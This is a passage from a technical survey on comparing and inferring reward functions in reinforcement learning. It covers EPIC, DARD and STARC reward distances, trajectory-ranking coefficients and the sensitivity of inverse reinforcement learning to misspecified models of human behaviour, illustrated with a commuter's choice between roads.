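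Computing this error requires training a policy on the learned reward and running it, which *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) calls the rollout method. Training takes a lot of computation, and a poor result may come from the training algorithm rather than the reward. A good result may hold only in the test environment. In one of the paper's gridworlds, two rewards have the same optimal policy as long as every move succeeds. One represents a path along the edge of a cliff, and the other has no cliff. Once the agent can slip, the optimal policy for the cliff reward takes a small penalty on every step to keep away from the edge. A test without slipping would have missed this difference.

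### Ranking whole trips

A person who can't put numbers on outcomes may still be able to rank them. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, a paper from 2025, uses such rankings to define the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how well a reward's ranking of trajectories agrees with a person's. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives the formula as

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)),

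where P is the number of pairs that both rank the same way, Q the number they rank in opposite ways, X₀ the number tied only under the reward, and Y₀ the number tied only for the person. The result runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

The driver's four possible trips show what the coefficient measures. The last column is a new inferred reward, which is correct except that it gives −60 for leaving a jam and −70 for staying in it.

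| Trip | True return | Return under the rival | Return with harsher jams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear motorway | −14 | −15.8 | −14 |
| Side streets | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| Jammed motorway, leaving | −23 | −15.8 | −59 |
| Jammed motorway, sitting it out | −32 | −24.8 | −68 |
| *Coefficient* | | 0.55 | 1 |

The rival gets a mediocre score even though it ranks all policies correctly when jams occur on one day in five. The score is a useful warning, because the rival's treatment of jams causes errors during the roadworks. The harsher reward gets a perfect score, but the motorway's average value under it is −23, so an agent that plans with it takes the side streets, at a regret of 4.2. The order of single trips doesn't determine how to weigh a likely good trip against an unlikely bad one. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) defines the coefficient for probability distributions over trajectories,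 so a person could also rank "the motorway, with a one-in-five chance of a jam" against the side streets. That comparison would expose the error, but only if the evaluator asked for it.

Researchers also use the coefficient when they have the true reward. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) prefers it to training policies, because finding an optimal policy for its long, continuous tasks is intractable. The paper also argues that a test of trained policies covers only the trajectories at the top of the ranking. That argument holds only if the set of trajectories is large and varied. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) takes its trajectories from training, so its results cover only the behaviour that training produced. Its new method scored 0.72, 0.60 and 0.63 on three simulated control tasks, against 0.65, 0.88 and 0.35 for the best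 older method on each.

### EPIC: remove shaping, then correlate

Gleave and colleagues wanted to compare rewards without training a policy. Their measure, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison or EPIC, first removes potential shaping by replacing each reward with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ],

where S and S′ are states drawn independently at random and A is a random action. The formula subtracts the average reward for leaving s and adds the discounted average reward for leaving s′. If shaping raises the potential of s by 1, every reward for leaving s falls by 1, but so does the average that the formula subtracts, and the change cancels. The last term removes any constant added to all rewards.

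The second step chooses a set of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and computes the correlation ρ between the two cleaned rewards over it. Correlation ignores positive scaling, so no separate normalisation is necessary. The distance is

√((1 − ρ)/2),

which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits regret, whatever the dynamics. If D is the distance between R and R̂, the regret under R of the best policy for R̂ is at most

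16K‖R‖₂ D/(1−γ).

Here ‖R‖₂ measures the size of the rewards, and K measures how thinly the coverage distribution covers the transitions that the two optimal policies make. With uniform coverage, K can be as large as the number of actions times the square of the number of states. At that maximum, 32 states and 4 actions give 16K = 65,536, so the bound is informative only for extremely small distances.

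The distance predicted performance much better than this constant suggests. In a maze task, Gleave and colleagues compared the true reward with four learned rewards and with Mirage, a reward they had designed to make the measure misleading. Mirage matches the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal.

| Reward | Distance, random behaviour | Distance, expert behaviour | Distance, mixture | True return of trained policy |
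|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 |
| Regression on reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −5.5 |
| Preference comparisons | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 |
| Adversarial method, states only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 |
| Adversarial method, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

The four learned rewards rank in the same order whichever behaviour supplies the transitions, and policies trained on the two with small distances also did well in a second maze with the wall moved. The adversarial methods train an agent and a reward together, and those original agents scored −5.4 and −5.1, so an evaluator who looked only at them would have accepted both rewards.

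The Mirage reward is another example of the rare-state problem. On the expert's transitions, it appears nearly identical to the true reward, and on random transitions it appears closer to the true reward than the reward learned by regression does. Only a mixture of the two reaches Mirage's false peak often enough to reveal the error. Gleave and colleagues therefore recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions, but an evaluator can't be sure that the coverage includes every false peak.

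### DARD: leave out impossible transitions

EPIC draws S and S′ independently, so many of its transitions can't happen. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A learned reward has never seen such a step, and its value there is arbitrary. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, DARD, keeps EPIC's two steps but draws next states from a model of the environment:

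C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″) ],

where S′ now follows from s, and S″ from s′.

One test of this diagnosis used a reward that was correct on possible transitions and random noise on the rest. In a task with bouncing balls, its distance from the true reward was 0.64 under EPIC and 0 under DARD, and a policy trained on it did at least as well as one trained on the true reward. The same problem affected learned rewards. In Reacher, a simulated robot arm task, a reward learned from preferences was slightly closer to the true reward under EPIC than one learned by regression (0.165 against 0.182), but the policies trained on them scored 33 and 82 respectively. Under DARD, the reward learned by regression was correctly ranked closer (0.050 against 0.064).

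DARD's accuracy depends on the dynamics staying much the same, whereas EPIC includes impossible transitions because they may become possible in another environment. Wulfe and colleagues found that DARD works poorly when all nearby transitions have similar rewards, as when a robot is rewarded for closeness to a goal and the time steps are short. The differences DARD measures are then so small that noise in the learned reward can obscure them.

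Skalse and colleagues also raise theoretical objections to DARD. The last term of its formula depends on both s and s′, which no shaping term can do, so the cleaned reward may rank policies differently from the original. That term can still include impossible transitions, and nobody has proved a regret bound for DARD.

### STARC: compare what is left of the policy ordering

Neither EPIC nor DARD removes next-state redistribution, which, like shaping, leaves the policy ordering unchanged. STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that removes both.

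First, choose any policy π, work out its value function V under the reward in question, and replace each reward with

E[ R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′) ],

where S′ follows the environment's dynamics. The result says how much better or worse it is to take action a once and then follow π than to follow π throughout. For the driver, let π be to take the motorway and leave any jam. Those two choices get 0, the side streets get −4.2 and sitting out a jam gets −10. The rival reward gives exactly the same four numbers.

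Next, we divide the list by its Euclidean length, which removes scaling. The length is √(4.2² + 10²) = 10.85, so the two non-zero entries become −0.39 and −0.92.

Finally, measure the Euclidean distance between the two standardised lists and halve it, so that the result lies between 0 and 1. Suppose an inferred reward is correct except that it puts sitting out a jam at −22 instead of −30. Its entries are −4.2 and −2, which become −0.90 and −0.43 after division, and its distance from the truth is

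½ × √((−0.39 + 0.90)² + (−0.92 + 0.43)²) ≈ 0.36.

The table below does the same for other inferred rewards. Its last column gives the largest possible loss from replacing one policy with another that the inferred reward ranks at least as high.

| Inferred reward | Euclidean distance | STARC distance | Regret of its best policy | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward × 100 | 4,229 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
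| Rival | 11.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sitting out a jam at −22 | 8 | 0.36 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Sitting out a jam at −15 | 15 | 0.85 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| True reward × −1 | 85 | 1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

With a policy that chooses at random as π, the 0.36 becomes 0.39 and the 0.85 becomes 0.86. (A distance of 1 always means the opposite ordering. Skalse and Abate put unrelated rewards at about 0.5, but for perpendicular lists the formula gives 0.71, as for EPIC. The distance from the zero reward to any reward that is not indifferent between all policies is 0.5.)

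### Why a small distance is both sufficient and necessary

Two theorems connect STARC distances to the last column. Let d be the distance between the true reward R and the inferred reward R̂, and let the range of R be the gap between its highest and lowest achievable returns, which is 4.2 for the driver. The first theorem says that there is a constant U such that, whenever R̂ ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁,

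J(π₁; R) − J(π₂; R) ≤ U × range × d.

So a small distance is sufficient for a low worst-case loss. The second theorem shows that it is also necessary, because there is a positive constant L such that, for some pair of policies that R̂ ranks in this way, the loss is *at least* L × range × d.

The proof of the first theorem takes the earlier argument, which covers errors that are small everywhere, and applies it to the standardised rewards. Undoing the standardisation then multiplies the bound by a factor proportional to the range.

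The second proof is geometric. A policy's return is a weighted sum of rewards, so each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are the weights, and each reward function corresponds to a direction in which return increases. The achievable points form a solid shape that contains a small ball. If R and R̂ point in different directions, the ball has two opposite points with equal returns under R̂ but different returns under R. The difference under R grows with the angle between the directions.

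Any other distance with both properties can therefore differ from a STARC distance only by constant factors. But U and L depend on the environment, and the theorems don't give their values, so no single distance counts as small in every environment. In the driver's case, the largest loss is 34 per cent of the range at a distance of 0.36, 53 per cent at 0.85 and 100 per cent at 1.

EPIC has neither property. Its regret bound depends on the size of the rewards instead of the range of returns, and redistribution can make the rewards enormous without changing that range. For example, if the earlier redistribution of 1,000 for a clear motorway and −4,000 for a jammed one is added to both the driver's true reward and its negative, the two rewards still rank all policies in opposite orders. But they now share most of what EPIC correlates, and larger additions can bring the distance between them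 arbitrarily close to zero.

The EPIC distance between two reward functions can also be positive when they have the same optimal policies in every environment. Suppose only one action in one state earns any reward, and that action has two possible outcomes. One reward function gives more reward for the first outcome, and the other gives more for the second. Under both, the best policy in any environment is to take that action as often as possible.

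Gleave and colleagues had already observed that no distance can guarantee a minimum regret in every environment, because in some environments actions make no difference. STARC avoids the problem by using a separate distance for each environment. In an environment where actions make no difference, all rewards are at distance zero.

### How well the distances predict regret

Skalse and colleagues tested 223 ways of comparing rewards on 49,152 pairs of rewards, in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. For each pair, they computed the regret of planning with one reward when the other is the true one, as a share of the range of possible returns. They then swapped the roles of the two rewards and averaged the two results.

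| Comparison | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| Euclidean distance between the raw numbers | 0.304 |
| The same after normalising | 0.618 |
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC | 0.856 |
| STARC with absolute instead of squared differences | 0.873 |
| STARC without normalising | 0.146 |

In this test, which varied the scale of the rewards at random, removing irrelevant differences helped only when combined with normalisation. STARC moderately outperformed EPIC and DARD, but the test probably favours STARC. Most of the rewards were drawn separately for each possible outcome of an action, which creates plenty of the redistribution that only STARC removes. The best score, 0.876, went to a measure outside the STARC family that removes only shaping but weights each transition by its probability. The test also measured regret only for optimal policies, so it does not check the theorems'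 stronger claim about all pairs.

The theorems assume finitely many states and actions. In larger environments, an evaluator has to estimate the distance from samples, and the estimates can be far off. In Reacher, Skalse and colleagues compared the true reward with a shaped version of it. The distance should have been 0, but the estimate was about 0.9. They didn't halve the distance, so the scale runs to 2. The estimated distance from the true reward was 1.26 for a reward with a second, less important target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward.

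The distances put the rewards in the right order, which is enough for choosing between candidates, but someone could learn little from a figure of 0.9 about whether a reward was safe to use. The researchers attribute the error to noise that always adds to the distance, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the negated reward should have scored 2 and came out lower. Noise that weakens the correlation between the two estimated rewards would explain both errors, because it pulls every distance towards 1.41, the figure for unrelated rewards.

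EPIC has a similar difficulty. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) points out that computing EPIC's cleaned rewards exactly requires every transition, which is feasible only in small environments.

### Is the worst case too strict?

An agent never has to choose between all pairs of policies. If it plans perfectly and stays in one environment, only the best policy for the inferred reward matters, and a reward that values sitting out a jam at −22 causes no loss. Its distance of 0.36 could then lead someone to reject an adequate reward. Skalse and colleagues call their definition of regret "fairly strong" and suggest that a weaker criterion might allow more permissive distances. Someone with a particular application could also measure the loss in that application directly.

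A strict standard is useful because agents rarely plan perfectly. Under that same inferred reward, sitting out every jam earns only 0.36 less than the best policy. A planner that stops within 0.4 of the best return could therefore end up sitting out every jam, which has a true regret of 1.8. The distance reflects this risk, but the regret of the best policy does not. Because training often stops short of the optimum, the strict standard seems worth using for most learned agents, even if it rules out some harmless rewards.

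A STARC distance, however, applies only to the environment dynamics used to compute it. With jams on one day in five, the rival reward is at distance zero from the true reward, yet it leads to the wrong road during the roadworks. Skalse and colleagues recommend using the dynamics of the environment where the agent will act. With jams on four days in five and the same reference policy, the rival's distance from the true reward is 0.26. If the evaluator doesn't know the future dynamics, EPIC is more informative despite its weaker theory, because it removes only differences that are harmless under any dynamics. Ranking single trips also distinguished the rival from the true reward, and it requires neither a model of the environment nor numerical rewards.

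### Judging a reward when the truth is unknown

*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends using reward distances for evaluation from recorded data when the data include the true rewards. Since data about a person's values don't include them, one workaround Gleave and colleagues suggest is to put substantial resources into a good stand-in for the true reward once, and compare later candidates with that. If the stand-in is within ε of the true reward, a candidate's distance from the true reward is at most its distance from the stand-in plus ε. Outside a benchmark, however, the evaluator has to assume a value for ε without being able to check it.

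The other suggestion is to learn rewards by several methods and see which rewards cluster, on the grounds that a result several methods reach is more likely to be correct. This works only if the methods make different mistakes. Methods that share a wrong assumption about how people choose can infer similar rewards that are all far from what the person wants.

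## How accurate must the model of the observed agent be?

If inference methods share a wrong assumption, it is most likely to be the behavioural model, the assumed link between what a person wants and what she does. Suppose someone walks to a café and finds it already closed. A learner that assumes she knew the opening hours will infer that she wanted a walk, and an assistant acting on that inference would suggest a park rather than another café. Steinhardt and Evans use this example in an essay on inferring human values, along with one of a man who takes a drug widely known to be ineffective. He may believe it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want the side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference.

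A learner can be as wrong about a person's plans as about what the person knows. In a simulation by Steinhardt and Evans, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Working gives her a reward of -1, waiting gives 0, and the reward for finishing falls very slightly each day, so a rational agent would do the task on the first day or never. Alice waits until the last day. After six days, a learner that assumes noisy optimality is very confident that the reward for finishing is too small to justify the work. When she does the work, the learner attributes the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate returns roughly to where it began. A learner that also allows for hyperbolic discounting, in which people give extra weight to immediate rewards and penalties, never becomes confident that Alice doesn't care about finishing.

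Checking predictions may not expose such errors. If someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100, the theory that she enjoys boring tasks predicts her actions correctly 99 per cent of the time. The theory that she is working towards the goal could reach 100 per cent, but a small mistake about her plan might bring it below 99, and a learner that selects for accuracy would then choose the wrong theory. The error would show only when a shortcut to the goal became available. Even a test of that kind would fail for a long-term smoker, Bob, who would keep smoking if an effective treatment existed. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour well in almost every situation, yet an assistant that offered him cigarettes would not be helping him.

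In these examples the behavioural model is badly wrong. Psychologists and engineers can improve such models but will never perfect them, so it matters whether the error in the inferred reward shrinks as the model improves. Two research groups have studied this and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

### The case that small mistakes stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, describe a reward by a list of parameters θ. The true parameters are θ⋆, and the learner picks the θ̂ that makes the recorded actions most likely under the assumed model. They measure the mismatch between the assumed and the real behaviour by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the average logarithm of the ratio of the real probability of the person's actions to their probability under the model, and it is zero when the two probabilities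 agree.

Hong and colleagues first show that if actions are continuous, then for any recordings and any assumed model, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose inferred parameters are far from the truth. In their example, an action is a number between 0 and 1, and θ determines which end is better. The only recorded action is 1, so the learner infers that θ is close to 1. The person's θ is actually close to 0, but she has a peculiar bias that multiplies the probability of actions in a tiny interval around 1 by a billion. The interval is so narrow that the bias hardly affects her overall behaviour. They consider this unlikely in practice, because the bias has to coincide exactly with the recorded actions, and the recording is unrepresentative of what she does.

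Their positive result needs a condition called strong log-concavity. For every action, the logarithm of its probability, as a function of θ, must curve downwards at a rate of at least c. The expected squared error is then at most proportional to the divergence D between the real and assumed behaviour at the true reward, averaged over the states that the person visits:

E ‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖² ≤ (2/c) × D.

Suppose the data are unlimited, and let L(θ) be the average negative log-probability of the person's actions under the assumed model. No model can bring L below the entropy of her actual behaviour, and L(θ⋆) exceeds that entropy by exactly D, so L(θ⋆) − L(θ̂) is at most D. But L has its minimum at θ̂ and curvature of at least c, so L(θ⋆) − L(θ̂) is also at least (c/2)‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖². Together these give the bound ‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖² ≤ 2D/c.

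The driver with two roads illustrates the theorem. Suppose an observer knows all her rewards except the one for the side streets, which must lie between −30 and −10. The observer also knows that β is 0.5, but assumes that she discounts at 0.89 when she discounts at 0.9. From the share of mornings on which she takes the motorway, the observer infers −19.88 for the side streets instead of −20. For her choice at home, D is about 0.00017 and c about 0.00019, so the theorem allows an error of up to 1.3 minutes. The real error is 0.12 minutes. The constant c is so small because she would take the motorway more than 99.9 per cent of the time if the side streets were worth −30, and such uniform behaviour reveals little about the exact reward.

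Log-concavity excludes people for whom an action becomes less attractive and then more attractive as a parameter rises. Hong and colleagues point out that this can happen without unusual psychology. In a small grid they describe, going up is the best move when the parameter is low or high, but not in between.

They also bound D for particular biases. If the person discounts at γ⋆ and the learner assumes γ̃, then D is at most

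2AR_max |γ̃ − γ⋆| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ⋆)),

where A is the number of actions and R_max the largest reward. This is a very loose bound. With five actions, a largest reward of 3 and discount factors of 0.97 and 0.98, it comes to 500, which guarantees nothing useful about θ. The reassurance has to come from experiments.

### Experiments with gridworlds, a lander and ten people

In the first experiments, simulated people moved through three grids of 8 by 4 cells, where 30 per cent of moves went in an unintended direction. They could risk crossing lava to reach a goal worth 3, or settle for a nearer waypoint worth 1. The learner had to infer the goal's reward. Some of the people underestimated how often moves went wrong, and others discounted the future too heavily. Increasing either bias increased both the divergence and the reward error, and a small divergence always went with a small error.

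The pattern was the same in Lunar Lander, a game where the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown parameter was the pad's horizontal position. The simulated players either misjudged how strongly the engines accelerate the craft or had not finished learning the game.

Finally, Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing a version with simpler controls. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the pooled recordings and treated it as the real human behaviour. They gave the learner models that mixed near-optimal play with this imitation policy in different proportions. The error in the inferred position shrank as the imitation policy's share of the model grew.

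This evidence is encouraging but limited. Every experiment inferred a single number, which left little room for ambiguity. In the human experiment, the series of models also progressed directly to the policy treated as the truth. In practice, a designer might correct one bias in a model and leave another that used to offset it. Skalse and Abate do cite broader support from Chan and colleagues (2021), who tried many models from behavioural psychology and found that wrong models can cause large errors, which shrink as the models improve.

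Hong and colleagues bound the error in the parameters, not the regret. They argue that nobody can bound performance without knowing the environment in which the agent will act, since some environments amplify small disagreements between rewards. This seems too pessimistic when the reward changes smoothly with its parameters. In the gridworlds, an error of e in the goal's value changes the reward of any step by at most e, so the earlier regret bound of 2e/(1−γ) holds under any dynamics. In Lunar Lander, however, a small error in the pad's position can mean landing beside it.

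### The case that small mistakes can be ruinous

Skalse and Abate ask for a guarantee that covers every reward the expert might have. Let f be the behavioural model that the learner assumes and g the expert's real way of behaving, where each is a rule that turns a reward into a policy. They call f ε-robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

- If f applied to R₁ and g applied to R₂ give the same policy, then R₁ and R₂ are at most ε apart.
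- If f gives the same policy for two rewards, those rewards are at most ε apart.
- Every policy that g can produce is one that f can produce.
- f and g differ for at least one reward.

The first condition is the most important. It guarantees that a learner assuming f ends up within ε of the true reward when the behaviour actually comes from g. Most of the results use STARC distance, which ranges from 0 to 1, to measure how far apart rewards are.

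The assumption of perfect optimality fails if ε is small, because two rewards can share their best policies but rank the others differently. Skalse and Abate found the exact condition under which Boltzmann-rational and maximum-causal-entropy models tolerate an expert's deviation. She must behave just as the model predicts for some other reward within ε of her own. A driver who consistently acts as though she disliked traffic jams slightly more than she does could meet this condition.

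An expert's policy can be arbitrarily close to the model's prediction and still fail to meet the standard. Skalse and Abate proved this for every model in which policies change continuously with rewards, including both noisy models. For example, multiplying the driver's rewards by 0.001 or by −0.001 gives two rewards with opposite rankings. With β at 0.5, she takes the motorway on 50.05 per cent of mornings under one and 49.95 per cent under the other, so a deviation of a tenth of a percentage point is enough to mistake one reward for the other.

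Skalse and Abate argue that excluding tiny rewards does not help, because adding the same large shaping term to both rewards makes the numbers big without changing the behaviour. Still, the driver in this example barely cares which road she takes, and the result looks alarming only because STARC distance does not reflect how little is at stake. If the observer knows that the choice matters to the driver by at least some fixed amount, and that she is not close to infallible, small enough deviations in behaviour do imply small changes in the ranking.

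### A slightly wrong discount factor

The results on wrong parameters are harder to dismiss. Estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, so a learner's discount factor will almost certainly be somewhat wrong.

Suppose an agent can go from home to work directly or through an intermediate place, and give that place a potential of Φ. Shaping at discount factor γ₁ adds γ₁Φ to the reward for arriving there and subtracts Φ from the reward for leaving. An agent that discounts at γ₁ values the later loss at γ₁Φ, so the two changes cancel. An agent that discounts at γ₂ values it at γ₂Φ, so for this agent the value of the indirect route changes by

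γ₁Φ − γ₂Φ = (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ.

A large enough potential Φ makes this sum arbitrarily large, however close γ₁ and γ₂ are, and the sign of Φ determines which route gains. A learner that assumes γ₁ cannot tell the original reward from the shaped one, although different routes may be optimal under the two rewards at γ₂.

Skalse and Abate generalised this to every environment in which actions influence what happens next. If the assumed discount factor differs at all from the expert's, no behavioural model that ignores shaping is ε-robust for any ε below 0.5. That covers all three standard models. The figure of 0.5 comes from a reward made up of nothing but shaping at the expert's discount factor, together with its negative. Both leave her indifferent, so she behaves identically under both, but at any other discount factor they rank policies in opposite orders and are at distance 1. Whatever the learner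 infers must therefore be at least 0.5 from one of them. (If the comparison uses the expert's own discount factor, the same construction at the learner's factor violates the second condition.)

### Wrong dynamics, wrong options and a harmless mistake

The same theorem holds for transition probabilities, with next-state redistribution in place of shaping. Skalse and Abate illustrate it with a grid whose edges wrap around. On a slippery floor, an agent that tries to go right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and likewise for the other directions. The first of two rewards gives 1 for any movement towards the right, −1 for any movement towards the left and 0 for straight up or down. The second gives −1 for straight right, 1 for straight left, 2 for either diagonal to the right, −2 for either diagonal to the left and 0 otherwise. On the slippery floor, trying to go right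 earns 1 on average under both rewards and trying to go left earns −1, so the two rewards produce the same behaviour. On a floor with good grip, the first rewards going right and the second rewards going left. An observer who is wrong about the floor can therefore infer the opposite of what the agent wants. A version of this problem arises even if the observer is only slightly wrong about the probabilities for a single action.

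An observer can also be wrong about which options the expert had. Skalse and Abate report that Freedman, Shah and Dragan showed in 2020 that a mistake about this choice set is catastrophic in some cases. For instance, suppose the motorway exit is closed for repairs, so the driver sits out every jam. An observer who doesn't know about the closure infers that she prefers to stay. When the exit reopens, an agent that plans with the inferred reward keeps her in the jam, with a regret of 1.8. Overlooking an option does less damage under the Boltzmann model. If the observer doesn't know that the driver could take a train, the ratio of motorway mornings to side-street mornings still reflects how she values the two roads.

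An error in β, by contrast, doesn't change the ranking of policies. If the observer assumes that β is 1 instead of 0.5, the driver's behaviour implies an advantage of 2.1 for the motorway and 5 for leaving a jam, instead of 4.2 and 10. All the differences halve, so the order of policies stays the same. In the maximum-causal-entropy model, an error in the weight of the entropy bonus also leaves the ranking unchanged. But the scale of the reward matters if the agent has to weigh the driver's time against something else, such as a toll or a passenger's wishes. In this example, the agent would give her time half the correct weight.

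### Why the two analyses disagree

Both groups study a slightly wrong discount factor, and both are right about the problem they set themselves. When the observer assumed 0.89 and one of the driver's rewards was unknown, the error was 0.12 minutes. Now suppose that all five are unknown. Her behaviour still reveals that the motorway is 4.2 better at the assumed discount factor γ̂, but it leaves open the average reward k for the rest of the motorway drive. An agent that plans with the inferred reward at her real discount factor of 0.9 gives the motorway an advantage of

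4.2 + (0.9 − γ̂)k,

and takes the wrong road if this is negative.

| Assumed discount factor | The agent takes the wrong road if k is below |
|---|---|
| 0.89 | −420 |
| 0.85 | −84 |
| 0.80 | −42 |
| 0.50 | −10.5 |

The true k is −12. An observer who knows that the rest of the drive takes about 12 minutes can assume any discount factor from 0.55 to 0.9 and still get the right road. An observer who knows nothing about k has no guarantee of getting the right road even at 0.89, because a reward with k at −500 fits the behaviour just as well. The papers therefore disagree largely about how much the learner knows before it sees any behaviour. Hong and colleagues assume a few parameters that the data determine uniquely, while Skalse and Abate's main theorems allow every possible reward.

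The groups also use different standards. Hong and colleagues average over recordings and measure the distance between parameters rather than between policy orderings. Skalse and Abate object to that choice, and also argue that most real data do not single out one reward and that it is unclear when log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues acknowledge all three points as limitations.

Skalse and Abate consider the worst case, in which a single pair of confusable rewards rules out robustness. They suggest relaxing this standard by restricting the rewards under consideration or by requiring only a high probability of a small error. If the true reward very probably belongs to a set of simple rewards, and the learner searches only that set, then proving robustness within the set is enough. But the designer has to be right about the set, which is a substantial assumption for human values.

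The positive result supports using an inferred reward to choose actions when a designer knows which features matter, the demonstrations determine their weights, and the reward varies smoothly with those weights. It also gives a reason to keep improving models of people. The negative results show that a good fit to behaviour does not justify acting on an unrestricted reward when the observed agent's discount factor or dynamics differ from the learner's.

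These results do not rule out acting on the reward in the setting where the learner inferred it. Their distance compares two rewards at a single discount factor, but an agent plans with a reward and a discount factor together. If the learner interprets a Boltzmann-rational driver using a discount factor of 0.89 and the agent plans with the same factor on the same roads, the two errors cancel, and the agent recovers the advantages of 4.2 and 10 implied by her behaviour, whatever k is. Errors also cancel if the learner and planner share a wrong belief about how often jams occur. However, an agent that plans this way also reproduces the expert's faults. If Bob heavily discounts his future health and regrets it, planning with the reward that best explains his smoking will lead to more smoking.

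Villin and colleagues extend their bound on regret in unseen environments to experts who depart from the assumed model. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features with bounded weights, the bound still holds, with an additional error proportional to how suboptimal the expert is. A wrong temperature, which is harmless by Skalse and Abate's standard, counts as an error here because the regret includes the entropy bonus, whose importance depends on the scale of the reward. The result doesn't address sensitivity to wrong dynamics, because it assumes the dynamics are known.

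### Assuming a short horizon on purpose

With few demonstrations, a wrong discount factor can even improve the agent's choices. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied learners that infer a reward and plan with it at a discount factor γ̂ below the expert's true γ₀. Up to a constant inside the logarithm, they bound the loss, with probability at least 1 − δ, by

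(2R_max/(1−γ̂)²) √(log(S|Π|/δ)/(2N)) + R_max (γ₀ − γ̂)/((1−γ₀)(1−γ̂)),

where N is the number of recorded actions, S the number of states and |Π| the number of policies that could be optimal at γ̂. A short-sighted planner has fewer such policies to choose from, so it is less likely to fit accidents in the data. This makes the first term smaller. The second term is the price of short-sightedness and disappears as γ̂ approaches γ₀. A discount factor somewhere in between should work best, and it should rise once data are plentiful.

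The formula is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size. For example, when γ₀ is 0.99 and γ̂ is 0.9, the second term alone is 90R_max, which is close to 100R_max, the upper limit on any policy's loss.

Xu and colleagues tested two standard algorithms on four kinds of grid, some with a few scattered goals and others with rewards that depended on nearby objects. The expert's discount factor was 0.99, but the algorithms did best with a lower one for every amount of data tried. A learner can find a suitable value without knowing the true one by setting aside a fifth of the demonstrations, learning a reward from the rest at each of 20 randomly drawn discount factors, and keeping the discount factor whose policy best predicts the actions it set aside. The resulting policies were almost as good as the best that the data allowed.

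This doesn't contradict the theorem about wrong discount factors, because Xu and colleagues judged each reward together with the discount factor that produced it. They also counted the states where the learned policy differed from the expert's in the same environment, so their experiments support using a short horizon for imitation. The experiments don't support learning a reward with a discount factor of 0.9 and then planning with it at 0.99 or in a different grid.

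### Evidence about the model itself

Since the discount factor matters so much, it would help to infer it rather than assume it. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the machine-learning literature with economists' work on the same problem. Researchers in both fields often treat the discount factor as known, but they can identify it along with the reward by observing experts with different planning horizons.

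Economists often derive the same exponential formula for choice probabilities by assuming that people choose optimally using information the observer lacks. The model predicts the same frequencies whether the driver takes the side streets on 11 per cent of mornings by mistake or for a good reason, but what an agent should do differs. If those trips are mistakes, the agent should correct them and always take the motorway. If she takes the side streets on days when she has to stop at a school, correcting her would make her worse off.

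More precise estimation cannot settle such questions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* points out that a learner with a wrong behavioural model still converges on a well-defined reward, but that this reward may not be the agent's. The paper's error bounds assume that the behavioural model is right and cover errors in estimating the policy and solving the Bellman equation.

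*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes learning to map behaviour directly to rewards instead of assuming a model of how people behave. The learner trains on examples of people's behaviour in tasks whose rewards are known or can be labelled. It can then account for regular mistakes that no designer modelled, provided that people make the same mistakes on tasks whose rewards are unknown.

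## Can behaviour alone separate wants from mistakes?

Without examples whose rewards are already known, a learner has to use the same actions to infer both what a person wants and how well she pursues it. Suppose the driver with two roads takes the motorway every morning and sits out every jam. She may want to save time and not realise that leaving at the exit is quicker, or she may like having an excuse to be late. Both explanations fit every recorded morning, and observing more mornings like these would not show which is right.

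### Planners and rewards

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) describes a person by a pair (p, R). R is her reward function. The planner p is a function that takes any reward function and returns a policy, so p contains all her skill, biases and false beliefs. A behavioural model such as Boltzmann rationality is a guess at the planner. A pair fits an observed policy π if p(R) = π.

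"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. One such planner returns π whatever reward function it receives. Even complete knowledge of a person's behaviour therefore rules out no reward function.

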